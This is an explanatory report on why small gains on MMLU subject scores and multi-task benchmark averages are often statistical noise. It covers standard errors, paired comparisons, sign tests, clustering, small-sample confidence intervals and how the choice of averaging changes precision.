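# Why small gains on MMLU subjects and multi-task averages are often noise

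## How MMLU subject scores and multi-task averages are made

In language model research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it answers correctly. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), one of the best-known benchmarks, is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. Researchers report MMLU scores by subject or as one average, and they also average MMLU with other benchmarks. Two models, or two versions of the same model, often score within a point of each other.

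Suppose an engineer has a working model and forty ideas for modifying it, such as rewording the prompt, running a layer twice or slightly changing a round of training. Each version is a configuration, meaning a model together with its settings, prompt, checkpoint (a saved state from training) or modification. The engineer scores all forty on college chemistry, an MMLU subject with 100 questions. The original model gets 50 right and the best of the forty gets 55. The engineer wants to know whether that version is better at chemistry or whether one of the forty was bound to score a few questions higher by chance.

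*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) studies models that run some of their layers more than once without retraining. The researchers screened configurations by their average score over 16 tasks. Two configurations gained 1.33 and 0.92 points on that average but then lost 1.21 and 1.38 points on the full MMLU, and the researchers dropped both from their main results. The 16-task average and MMLU measure slightly different things, so a modification could in principle help one and hurt the other. But the researchers attribute the reversal to overfitting, and they warn against trusting gains of less than a point on the 16-task average, especially when it includes MMLU subjects with 100 to 300 questions.

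### The questions and the subjects

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3, the largest model tested in the paper, scored 43.9%.

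MMLU's questions are divided into three sets. The development set has five questions per subject, which serve as worked examples at the top of the prompt (hence "5-shot" in reports of MMLU scores). The validation set has 1,540 questions and is for choosing settings. The rest form the test set, which is used for the published scores. The paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the released version has 14,042, the number generally used. A few of these are repeats, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page gives a count of 13,937 distinct questions.

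The subjects differ greatly in size. EvalScope's *MMLU*, the documentation of an evaluation toolkit, lists ten subjects with 100 test questions each, including abstract algebra, college chemistry, medical genetics and US foreign policy. Management has 103 and econometrics 114. The median subject, college medicine, has 173. Professional law has 1,534, moral scenarios 895 and the catch-all subject "miscellaneous" 783.

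Hendrycks and colleagues set a minimum of 100 test questions per subject and noted that this is longer than most exams for people. That is a reasonable defence of a test meant to distinguish a near-random model from an expert, but it helps much less when two scores are one percentage point apart, because that is a difference of one question in a 100-question subject.

Methods for getting an answer from a model also vary. The original method counts whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability. lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, the documentation of a widely used open-source evaluation program, gives the same rule for multiple-choice questions. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, instead had models write out their answers for Stanford's HELM leaderboard, partly because many commercial services do not reveal the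 probabilities.

These choices change scores by more than the differences at issue here. When Mai and Liang scored 25 models with near-uniform prompts, their results differed from the developers' own by as much as 5.0 points (Claude 2.1 fell from 78.5% to 73.5%). They also point out that Google had compared a Gemini Ultra score of 90.04%, obtained with an elaborate prompting method, to a GPT-4 score obtained with the ordinary 5-shot prompt. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the ordinary prompt. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same prompt and scoring method for both, even before considering chance.

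### Two kinds of average

There are two common ways to turn 57 subject scores into one number. The macro-average is the mean of the subject scores, with each subject counting equally whatever its size. The pooled average, also known as the micro-average, is the share of all questions answered correctly, with each question counting equally. They can rank two models in opposite orders. Here is an invented example with two subjects at their real sizes:

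| | Abstract algebra (100 questions) | Professional law (1,534 questions) | Macro-average | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 right (50.0%) | 767 right (50.0%) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Model B | 46 right (46.0%) | 798 right (52.0%) | 49.0% | 51.7% |

Model B answers 27 more questions correctly and leads by 1.7 points on the pooled average. It trails by a point on the macro-average because it answers four fewer algebra questions correctly, and each algebra question counts as much as fifteen law questions in that average.

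The same thing happens to a lesser degree on the full test. Thirty-one of the 57 subjects have fewer than 200 questions each. Together they contain 28% of the questions, so they account for 28% of the pooled average but 54% of the macro-average. Professional law alone accounts for 11% of the pooled average and under 2% of the macro-average.

Hendrycks and colleagues computed accuracy "across all examples and tasks" and labelled their overall result a weighted average, which is the pooled convention. The main evaluation software, lm-evaluation-harness, also weights each MMLU subject by its size unless the user switches the weighting off, according to its *Groups & Benchmarks*. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* instead gives macro-averages by default and lists the pooled scores separately. The pooled scores are 79.0% for the pre-trained Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters and 85.4%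 for the one with 405 billion. Meta's model card *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* gives macro-averages of 79.3% and 85.2% for the same two models. The larger model's lead is therefore half a point wider with pooled scores (6.4 points) than with macro-averages (5.9 points).

The gap between the two averages can be wider for smaller models. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, give both averages for six open models, and the macro-average is 1.1 to 2.1 points higher for all six. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B are practically tied on the pooled average, at 58.23% and 58.25%, but Qwen3 1.7B leads on the macro-average, 60.27% to 59.54%. Comparing a macro-average from one paper with a pooled average from another could therefore show a gain of a point or two that comes only from the difference in averaging.

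Some averages leave out most of the test. Mai and Liang note that an earlier leaderboard, HELM Lite, used only five MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. All five are at or near the minimum size, and together they have 514 questions.

Averages over separate benchmarks have the same issue. If 16 tasks count equally, a task with 100 questions has as much weight as one with 10,000, and 16 more correct answers on the small task raise the average by one percentage point.

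### Question noise and answer noise

In the engineer's case, the model's 55% in chemistry is an estimate of how well it would do on chemistry questions of this kind in general. Chance can throw the estimate off in two ways, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. This report uses the plainer terms question noise and answer noise.

Question noise arises because the benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have included. The students who compiled the college chemistry test could have found another hundred equally suitable questions. A model that can correctly answer half of all suitable questions might get 50 right on the actual set and 46 or 55 on the other, depending on which topics came up.

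Answer noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Many models write their answers by drawing each word at random from a set of likely ones. If a model picks the right letter for a chemistry question on seven runs out of ten, that question adds to its chemistry score on only those seven runs.

Scoring by the most probable letter removes nearly all of the answer noise. The same model with the same prompt computes the same four probabilities each time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines that can change the answer when two letters are nearly tied. The engineer could run the test ten times and get 55 each time. The question noise would remain, because all ten runs would use the same hundred questions, so getting the same score each time doesn't make it precise.

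Wang gives an example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. If each model would get about half of such questions right in general, the number correct out of a fresh hundred would typically vary by about 5 in either direction, so a lead of 2 is not unusual. Wang grants that question noise does not matter when the goal is to master the published list of questions, as in some driving-theory tests, but hardly anyone cares about MMLU's hundred chemistry questions in that way.

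Wang also counts changes in prompt format, settings and training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) as possible sources of answer noise. Almost any modification in the forty configurations will shift the four answer probabilities a little and change the answers to some near-tied questions, whether or not it is related to chemistry.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited questions of the same kind would give. In Wang's example it is 5 points. Evaluation software often prints it after a plus-or-minus sign. For example, vLLM's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* page lists an MMLU score of 68.67% with a standard error of 0.37 points, and a score of 48.98% with a standard error of 7.22 points on the accountancy section of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. The second standard error is larger because that section is small,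 while the MMLU score draws on some 14,000 questions.

A confidence interval is a range built by a method that contains the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. That is roughly 67.9% to 69.4% for the MMLU score just mentioned, and roughly 40% to 60% for a model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. The figure after the plus-or-minus sign is one standard error, so it is about half the margin many readers may assume.

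These intervals describe one score at a time. The engineer has two scores on the same hundred questions, so can make a paired comparison, which compares the two configurations question by question. Only the discordant questions, which one configuration gets right and the other gets wrong, contribute to the difference in scores. A rise from 50 to 55 could come from five questions gained and none lost, or from twenty gained and fifteen lost. The second case looks much more like chance, since a fair coin could easily land heads twenty times in thirty-five tosses.

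In real comparisons, many answers can switch between right and wrong while the score barely moves. In *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* (2026), GPT-4o mini answered 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, first directly and then with a step of reflection. Reflection turned 237 right answers wrong and 236 wrong answers right, so 473 results changed but the score fell by only one question.

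### Where MMLU stands in 2026

The strongest models have little room left to improve on MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several score above 90%, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no MMLU score. Developers may leave a benchmark out for reasons other than saturation, as the same study acknowledges. Errors in the answer key are part of the reason so little room is left. Wolfe, in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, cites an audit which estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

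MMLU is still commonly used to test models below the frontier. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 questions. They argue that the overall score mainly reflects recall of facts and, to a lesser extent, reasoning. If so, MMLU is a reasonable check on whether a model has kept its knowledge after being compressed, edited or fine-tuned, which is how many researchers now use it.

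*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), for example, tested models shrunk by deleting whole layers. The researchers used 285 validation questions, five per subject, to choose which layers to delete, and kept the test questions for the final score. With 16 layers removed from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, their method scored 57.6% and a rival method scored 54.8%. With 24 removed, their method led by one point, 31.2% to 30.2%, and both scores were not far above guessing.

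Other checks use far fewer questions. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, used 200 questions from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked portion of MMLU. In one arm of the study, repeated measurements of the untrained model ranged from 55.0% to 64.5%. Papers also still report scores for individual subjects. One row of results in *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models told to answer without reasoning first, covers the 100 questions on medical genetics and includes scores of 97.0%, 96.0%, 95.0% and 96.0%, where each one-point difference is a single question.

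The harder benchmarks that have replaced MMLU for frontier models are often even smaller. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, has 500 problems by Wang's count. Wolfe reports that BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, has 200 questions per task, except for one task with 120, and that GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 198. Each GPQA Diamond question is worth half a point, so two models that answer each question once either tie or differ by at least that much.

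## Theory: the error in a score from 100 questions

### The standard error of one score

Suppose a configuration would answer a share p of all suitable chemistry questions correctly. If we pick one of those questions at random and score it 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean score is p. A right answer has probability p and lies 1 − p above the mean, while a wrong answer has probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

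Now pick N questions independently. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of right answers has a variance of Np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by N, which divides the variance by N². The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

Nobody knows p, so evaluation software substitutes the measured score. For a score of 70% on 100 questions, the formula gives √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points. For 70% on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, it gives 0.39 points. The full test has 140 times as many questions, but the error is only about 12 times smaller because it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

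| Questions | Value of one question | Standard error at 70% | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (college chemistry) | 1.00 point | 4.6 points | ±9.0 points |
| 173 (college medicine) | 0.58 points | 3.5 points | ±6.8 points |
| 1,534 (professional law) | 0.07 points | 1.2 points | ±2.3 points |
| 14,042 (full test) | 0.01 points | 0.39 points | ±0.76 points |

Each question in a 100-question subject is worth one point, so the smallest possible gain is less than a quarter of the standard error. The standard error is a little larger for scores near 50% (5.0 points) and smaller for high scores (3.0 points at 90%).

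Published charts often make the error look smaller than this. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that when AI companies draw error bars at all, they usually show one standard error either side of the score, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference.

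### Comparing two configurations on the same questions

The engineer with forty modifications wants to know the error in the difference between two scores. Both configurations were tested on the same 100 questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison cancels that shared part of the error. If the configurations had been tested on separate sets of questions, their errors would combine as √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 6.5 points for two scores near 70% on 100 questions each.

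To see how much it cancels, score each question by what the modification did to it: +1 for a wrong answer turned right, −1 for a right answer turned wrong, and 0 for no change. Let g be the share of questions gained and l the share lost. The average of these scores is g − l, the gain in accuracy. Squaring them turns every discordant question into a 1 and leaves the others at 0, so the average square is the discordant share, d = g + l. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, which gives:

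paired standard error = √((d − (g − l)²)/N)

When the gain is small, this is very nearly √(d/N). Wang derives the same variance from the rates at which each model beats the other.

If a modification changes ten results on a 100-question subject, seven for the better and three for the worse, the gain is 4 points. The paired standard error is √((0.10 − 0.0016)/100), or 3.1 points, about half the unpaired figure. Even so, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −2 to +10 points.

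The sign test is a more exact way to judge the same result. It assumes that the modification has no overall effect, so each discordant question was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes of ten tosses, 176 (17%) contain seven or more heads. The modification could also have done harm, so the two-sided test includes equally uneven splits in the other direction, which doubles the figure to 34%. This is the p-value, the chance that a modification with no overall effect would split ten discordant questions at least as unevenly as 7 to 3.

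Wang shows that the sign test, the variance formula and the bootstrap (which resamples the questions many times and recalculates the gain) all lead to the same approximate rule: a gain is significant at the 5% level if the net number of questions gained, divided by the square root of the number of discordant questions, is more than 1.96. This works well when there are many discordant questions. Here, a net gain of 4 from 10 discordant questions gives 4/√10 = 1.26, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.21 instead of the exact 0.34. For a single MMLU subject, it is better to calculate the exact p-value from the binomial distribution, treating each discordant question as a coin toss.

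Counting them also gives a hard lower limit. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. If five questions change and all five improve, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.063. With six it is 2/64, or 0.031. So at least six discordant questions, all in the same direction, are needed, and any losses raise the bar:

| Discordant questions out of 100 | Closest split that reaches p < 0.05 | Gain | p-value |
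|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 points | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 8 points | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 10 points | 0.041 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 12 points | 0.043 |

The engineer's rise from 50 to 55 fails this test no matter which answers changed. If the modification gained five correct answers and lost none, the p-value is 0.063. If it gained twenty and lost fifteen, the p-value is 0.50. These p-values apply to a single comparison chosen in advance, but the engineer picked the best of forty. The modification may still help, because a test this weak would miss most real improvements of a few points.

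On the full benchmark, differences below one point can be real when both configurations answer every question. If 10% of the 14,042 answers change, about 1,404 questions are discordant and the paired standard error is √(0.10/14,042), or 0.27 points. Gaining 740 questions and losing 664 would then raise the score by 0.54 points, with a p-value of about 0.045. A gain of a full point would be 3.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about once in 5,000 comparisons.

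The threshold depends on how many answers change. In the experiment with GPT-4o mini and reflection, 473 of 3,000 answers changed, or 16%. At that rate, the paired standard error on the full MMLU would be 0.34 points and the threshold about 0.66 points. A reader who has two published scores near 70% but not the question-by-question results has to use the unpaired formula, which raises the threshold to about 1.1 points.

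### Miller's recommendations

These formulas are old, but few developers applied them to language models before *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set them out for that purpose. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. For comparing models, Miller mainly recommends analysing the differences in their scores question by question. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because the models have already answered the same questions. Miller also asks developers to publish the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

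In an invented example from the paper, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 mathematics questions, and each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be 1.0 point. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, pairing reduces it to 0.7 points, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points.

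Miller's second major point makes errors larger. The basic formula assumes that questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones, such as several questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/N²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

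Here SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every such pair in every group and counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary formula is correct. For a paired comparison, the same calculation uses the question-by-question differences instead of the scores.

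Miller measured the size of the correction on real results from Anthropic's models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Because the error is three times as large, DROP's 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Correcting for clustering can also change whether a difference is significant. Miller's two invented models differ by 2.7 points on MGSM, where each question appears in several languages. Treating the questions as independent gives each score a standard error of 0.9 points, which makes the difference look significant even without pairing. With pairing and clustering, the 95% interval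 for the difference is −6.1 to +0.7 points, which includes zero.

Clustering also affects the sign test, because ten discordant questions about one passage are closer to one coin toss than to ten. The clearest case in MMLU is the hundred or so repeated questions. They are too few to affect the full score much, but a few repeats or closely related questions could matter in a subject with only 100 questions.

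Miller also splits the variance into a part from the choice of questions (question noise) and a part from randomness in the answers (answer noise). Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces only the answer noise. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. For multiple-choice questions, scoring each question by the probability the model gives to the right letter removes the answer noise without repeats.

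MMLU's usual scoring method, which counts only the most probable letter, helps less. It has the same effect as setting the model's randomness (its "temperature") to zero, which Miller advises against doing just to reduce noise. In a true-or-false version of the example, it rounds every question's chance of success to 0 or 1, and the variance from the choice of questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. On 100 questions the standard error is then 5.0 points, the same as for one random answer per question. Scoring by probabilities would give 2.9 points, but it measures something slightly different, which is how often the model would be right if it answered at random according to its own probabilities.

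### When the usual interval fails

A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of a score relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should not rely on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. They add that large benchmarks often consist of small sub-tasks that need separate analysis, as is the case when researchers report MMLU by subject.

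They tested the usual interval on simulated benchmarks, for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 in total. They ran the whole experiment five times and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy, a figure called coverage.

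With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, and both methods did worse with fewer questions.

The failure is most obvious for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 100 questions right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which implies that the model could never make a mistake. A score of 97%, which *Thinking Inertia* reports in one of its results on medical genetics, gets an interval from 93.7% to 100.3%.

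Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, both easy to compute with standard software. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the measured score. For 97 right out of 100, the interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. If the true accuracy were 91.5%, for instance, the standard error would be 2.8 points, so a score of 97% would be about 1.96 standard errors away.

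The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. The updated distribution is a Beta distribution whose parameters are the number of right answers plus one and the number of wrong answers plus one. For 97 right and 3 wrong, these are 98 and 4, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 91.6% to 98.9%.

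| Right out of 100 | Usual interval | Wilson | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 61.0–79.0% | 60.4–78.1% | 60.4–78.1% |
| 97 | 93.7–100.3% | 91.5–99.0% | 91.6–98.9% |
| 100 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% | 96.4–100% |

Wang accepts that the usual method does poorly below a few hundred questions but replies that with 100 questions "the errors are only significant in the tails". This probably refers to extreme confidence levels, such as 99.5%, where small departures from the bell curve matter most. The errors are also significant mainly at extreme scores. If the true accuracy is 70%, the usual interval for 100 questions contains it almost exactly 95% of the time. If the true accuracy is 97%, this coverage falls to about 80%. The figure of 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, so it understates the problem for very high and very low scores and overstates it for middling ones.

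For a subject score around 70%, the choice of method hardly matters. All three intervals are about 18 points wide, so a one-point gain could be noise under any of them. For scores in the high nineties, the Wilson or Beta-Bernoulli interval is clearly better. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the alternatives take no more effort and do no worse on large benchmarks. They do not claim that there is a sharp cut-off in the number of questions.

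Their simulations found more serious problems with complicated designs. With small samples of grouped questions, Miller's clustered standard error also had poor coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups came close to the target coverage. Miller's examples have at least 250 groups, so the two papers don't really conflict, but the clustered standard error would be unreliable for a subject with only a handful of groups. Simulated paired comparisons had similar problems in small samples. The exact sign test doesn't assume a bell curve, which is another reason to use it on single subjects.

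### Does question noise count if the questions never change?

All these calculations treat the questions as a random sample, but nobody drew MMLU's questions at random. Every developer uses the same 14,042 questions, so one could argue that there is no sampling error.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) develops methods for scores on a fixed set of problems. It gives the example of a model that always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest. The model scores 50% on every run, so the score has no error as a measure of performance on those problems, yet an interval designed for randomly drawn problems would be no narrower than usual. MMLU is very close to this example when the model's most probable letter is taken as its answer, because each answer is then nearly always the same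 from run to run.

According to Ye, the fixed set is the proper target when researchers report performance on a published benchmark or compare two models on the same problems. The wider population is the target when the problems represent a class of tasks. Ye gives the example of studying whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. It calls performance on the included questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It leaves the choice to the evaluator but adds that evaluators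 often want to make the broader claim.

The choice can change the error a great deal. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. For the typical model, treating the 495 runs under one prompt as independent questions gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for performance on the 99 problems themselves. With the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

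Zhou and colleagues admit that their population is an idealisation too. They used all the public problems from the most recent period on one website, not a random sample, so they report results for both targets. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a subset of a fixed bank of questions to estimate a model's accuracy on that bank only, and does not assume that the questions are independent draws.

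Much of the dispute goes away once the claim is stated precisely. "This version answered 55 of the 100 chemistry questions and the original answered 50" needs no allowance for question noise, but "This version is better at chemistry" does. So does a claim that a compressed model has kept its knowledge or that a modification will help on other tests. Most papers that report a small gain are meant to persuade readers of a broader claim of this kind. The gains in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that reversed on the full MMLU were real for the questions in the 16 tasks.

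The lack of random sampling is a fair criticism of the formulas, but it doesn't make small gains more believable. If the students who compiled MMLU chose unrepresentative questions, the score has a bias in addition to its standard error, and no formula based on N measures that bias. Someone who rejects the imaginary population can still use the sign test, which, as Wang explains, treats the outcome of each comparison as random, rather than the choice of questions. A split of 7 to 3 still has a p-value of 0.34, so it isn't unusual if changes are equally likely in either direction.

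## Theory: what averaging over many subjects does to the error

A score on one 100-question subject has a standard error of nearly five points, which is one reason to average over many subjects. A lucky set of chemistry questions doesn't affect the score on the law questions, so the errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on each subject's weight in the average.

### The standard error of a macro-average

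Let K be the number of subjects and m_k the number of questions in subject k, whose score has a standard error of SE_k. Summing the K scores adds up their variances, and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², just as with individual questions:

standard error of the macro-average = (1/K) × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²)

Now suppose the model has the same accuracy p in every subject. Each SE_k² is then p(1 − p)/m_k, and the formula becomes:

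standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N_eff), where N_eff = K²/(1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m_K)

This is the formula for a single test, with the number of questions replaced by N_eff, the effective number of questions. N_eff is the size of a single test that would have the same error. It equals the number of subjects, K, times the harmonic mean of their sizes, which is K divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the sizes. Small numbers pull a harmonic mean down sharply. For two subjects with 100 and 1,500 questions, the ordinary mean is 800 but the harmonic mean is 187.5.

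For the 57 subject sizes that EvalScope lists, the reciprocals add up to 0.341. The harmonic mean is therefore 167, compared with an ordinary mean of 246, and the effective number of questions is about 9,530. At 70% accuracy, the macro-average has a standard error of 0.47 points, compared with 0.39 points for the pooled average. In terms of precision, choosing the macro-average is like throwing away a third of the test. (Real models do better in some subjects than others, which makes both errors about 5% smaller.)

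The same reasoning works for a paired comparison, with the discordant share in place of p(1 − p). If a modification switches 10% of the answers in every subject between right and wrong, the paired standard error is 0.32 points for the macro-average and 0.27 for the pooled average. The smallest significant gains are then about 0.64 and 0.52 points, so a gain of 0.6 points could be significant on the pooled average but not on the macro-average.

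Most of the error in the macro-average comes from the small subjects. The ten subjects with exactly 100 questions contain 7% of the questions but contribute 29% of the variance. The 31 subjects with fewer than 200 questions contribute 74%. Professional law, the largest subject, contributes 0.2%.

### One small task can dominate a suite

The imbalance is far worse when researchers average whole benchmarks of different sizes. Wang warns that a plain average of MMLU and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, is probably worse than MMLU alone. A model that solves half of the HumanEval problems has a standard error of 3.9 points on that benchmark, ten times the 0.39 points for MMLU. The error of the average is:

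½ × √(0.39² + 3.9²) = 1.96 points

Adding HumanEval makes the error five times as large, and HumanEval accounts for 99% of the variance. Solving one more HumanEval problem raises the average by 0.3 points, the same increase as 86 more correct answers on MMLU.

Whether the average is worse than MMLU depends on what the modification does. An improvement shows up more clearly in the average only if the gain on HumanEval is about nine times the gain on MMLU. A change aimed at programming could easily produce a gap that large, but a slight general improvement probably wouldn't. A developer who cares about programming also can't learn much about it from MMLU, even when the score is precise.

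Suites of many small tasks have a milder form of the same problem. If 16 equally weighted tasks have 200 questions each, the effective number of questions is 3,200. If 10% of answers change, a gain must be about 1.1 points to be significant, even if the researchers tried only one configuration. That fits the warning in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* against trusting gains of less than a point on its 16-task average.

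Small evaluations also carry most of the weight in at least one prominent index of frontier models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, introduced in November 2026, which combines nine evaluations. Six of them have between 40 and 132 tasks each and together make up 70% of the index. With unequal weights w_k, the variance of an average is the sum of w_k² × SE_k². If every item counted as simply right or wrong on one attempt, the suite's 5,156 items would give about the same precision as 840 equally weighted ones, and a model scoring 50% would have a standard error of 1.7 points.

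The real error is probably lower, because five of the six small evaluations average several attempts at each task. Pairing would further reduce the error of a comparison. Still, the physics evaluation CritPt has 40 problems and a weight of 10%, so a model that solves one more of them on every attempt gains a quarter of a point on the index.

### If the subjects are a sample too

So far the 57 subjects have been fixed, and only the questions within them could have been different. But whoever compiled MMLU could also have included other subjects, such as music theory or agriculture. If the 57 are a sample of possible subjects, the variance of the macro-average has a second part:

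variance = τ²/K + (SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²)/K²

Here τ is the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy across subjects. More questions per subject shrink the second term, but only more subjects can reduce the first.

Lin and colleagues develop this idea for exchangeable questions, meaning that reordering the questions would not change the probability of any pattern of right and wrong answers. De Finetti's theorem implies that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws once some hidden quantity is known. In MMLU, the hidden quantity is the model's true accuracy in the subject. The error in a score therefore comes partly from the draw of questions, given that accuracy, and partly from the accuracy itself, which would have been different in another subject.

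They tested six open models on all 14,042 questions:

| Model | Pooled average | Macro-average | Standard deviation between subjects | 95% margin, independent questions | 95% margin, subjects as a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.09% | 46.53% | 9.7 points | ±0.82 | ±3.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.23% | 54.61% | 15.0 points | ±0.83 | ±4.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.23% | 59.54% | 16.9 points | ±0.82 | ±5.20 |
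| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.25% | 60.27% | 11.7 points | ±0.82 | ±4.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.42% | 72.54% | 15.5 points | ±0.75 | ±5.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.36% | 76.44% | 12.3 points | ±0.72 | ±4.70 |

Gemma 3 4B scored 26.5% on its worst subject and 87.2% on its best. To check whether such differences were more than noise from the choice of questions, Lin and colleagues repeatedly split each subject's questions into random halves and compared the subjects' scores on the two halves. Within MMLU's four broad domains, average correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, so subjects that were hard for a model in one half were usually hard in the other.

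The margins in the last column are four to seven times as wide as the usual ones. They are cautious because they come from an inequality that sets an upper limit on the error. A simpler estimate divides the standard deviation between subjects by √57, which gives margins of about ±2.5 to ±4.4 points. With both methods, the choice of subjects adds much more uncertainty to the average than the choice of questions within them.

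None of this applies if the target is just the full MMLU score. When researchers estimate that score from a random subset of questions, the part of the error due to the hidden accuracies cancels, because the subset and the full test share them. The same kind of inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that 5,000 random questions give a score within 1.54 points of the full pooled average. So 5,000 questions estimate the MMLU score more precisely than all of MMLU estimates a model's performance across subjects of that kind.

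Treating the subjects as a sample also changes which average is more precise. The pooled average leans heavily on a few large subjects, so it is worth only about 30 equally weighted subjects (the squared total number of questions divided by the sum of the squared subject sizes). For a model with 70% accuracy and a true standard deviation of 15 points between subjects, the figures are:

| | Pooled average | Macro-average |
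|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 14,042 | 9,530 |
| Standard error, subjects fixed | 0.39 points | 0.47 points |
| Effective number of subjects | 30 | 57 |
| Standard error, subjects as a sample | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |

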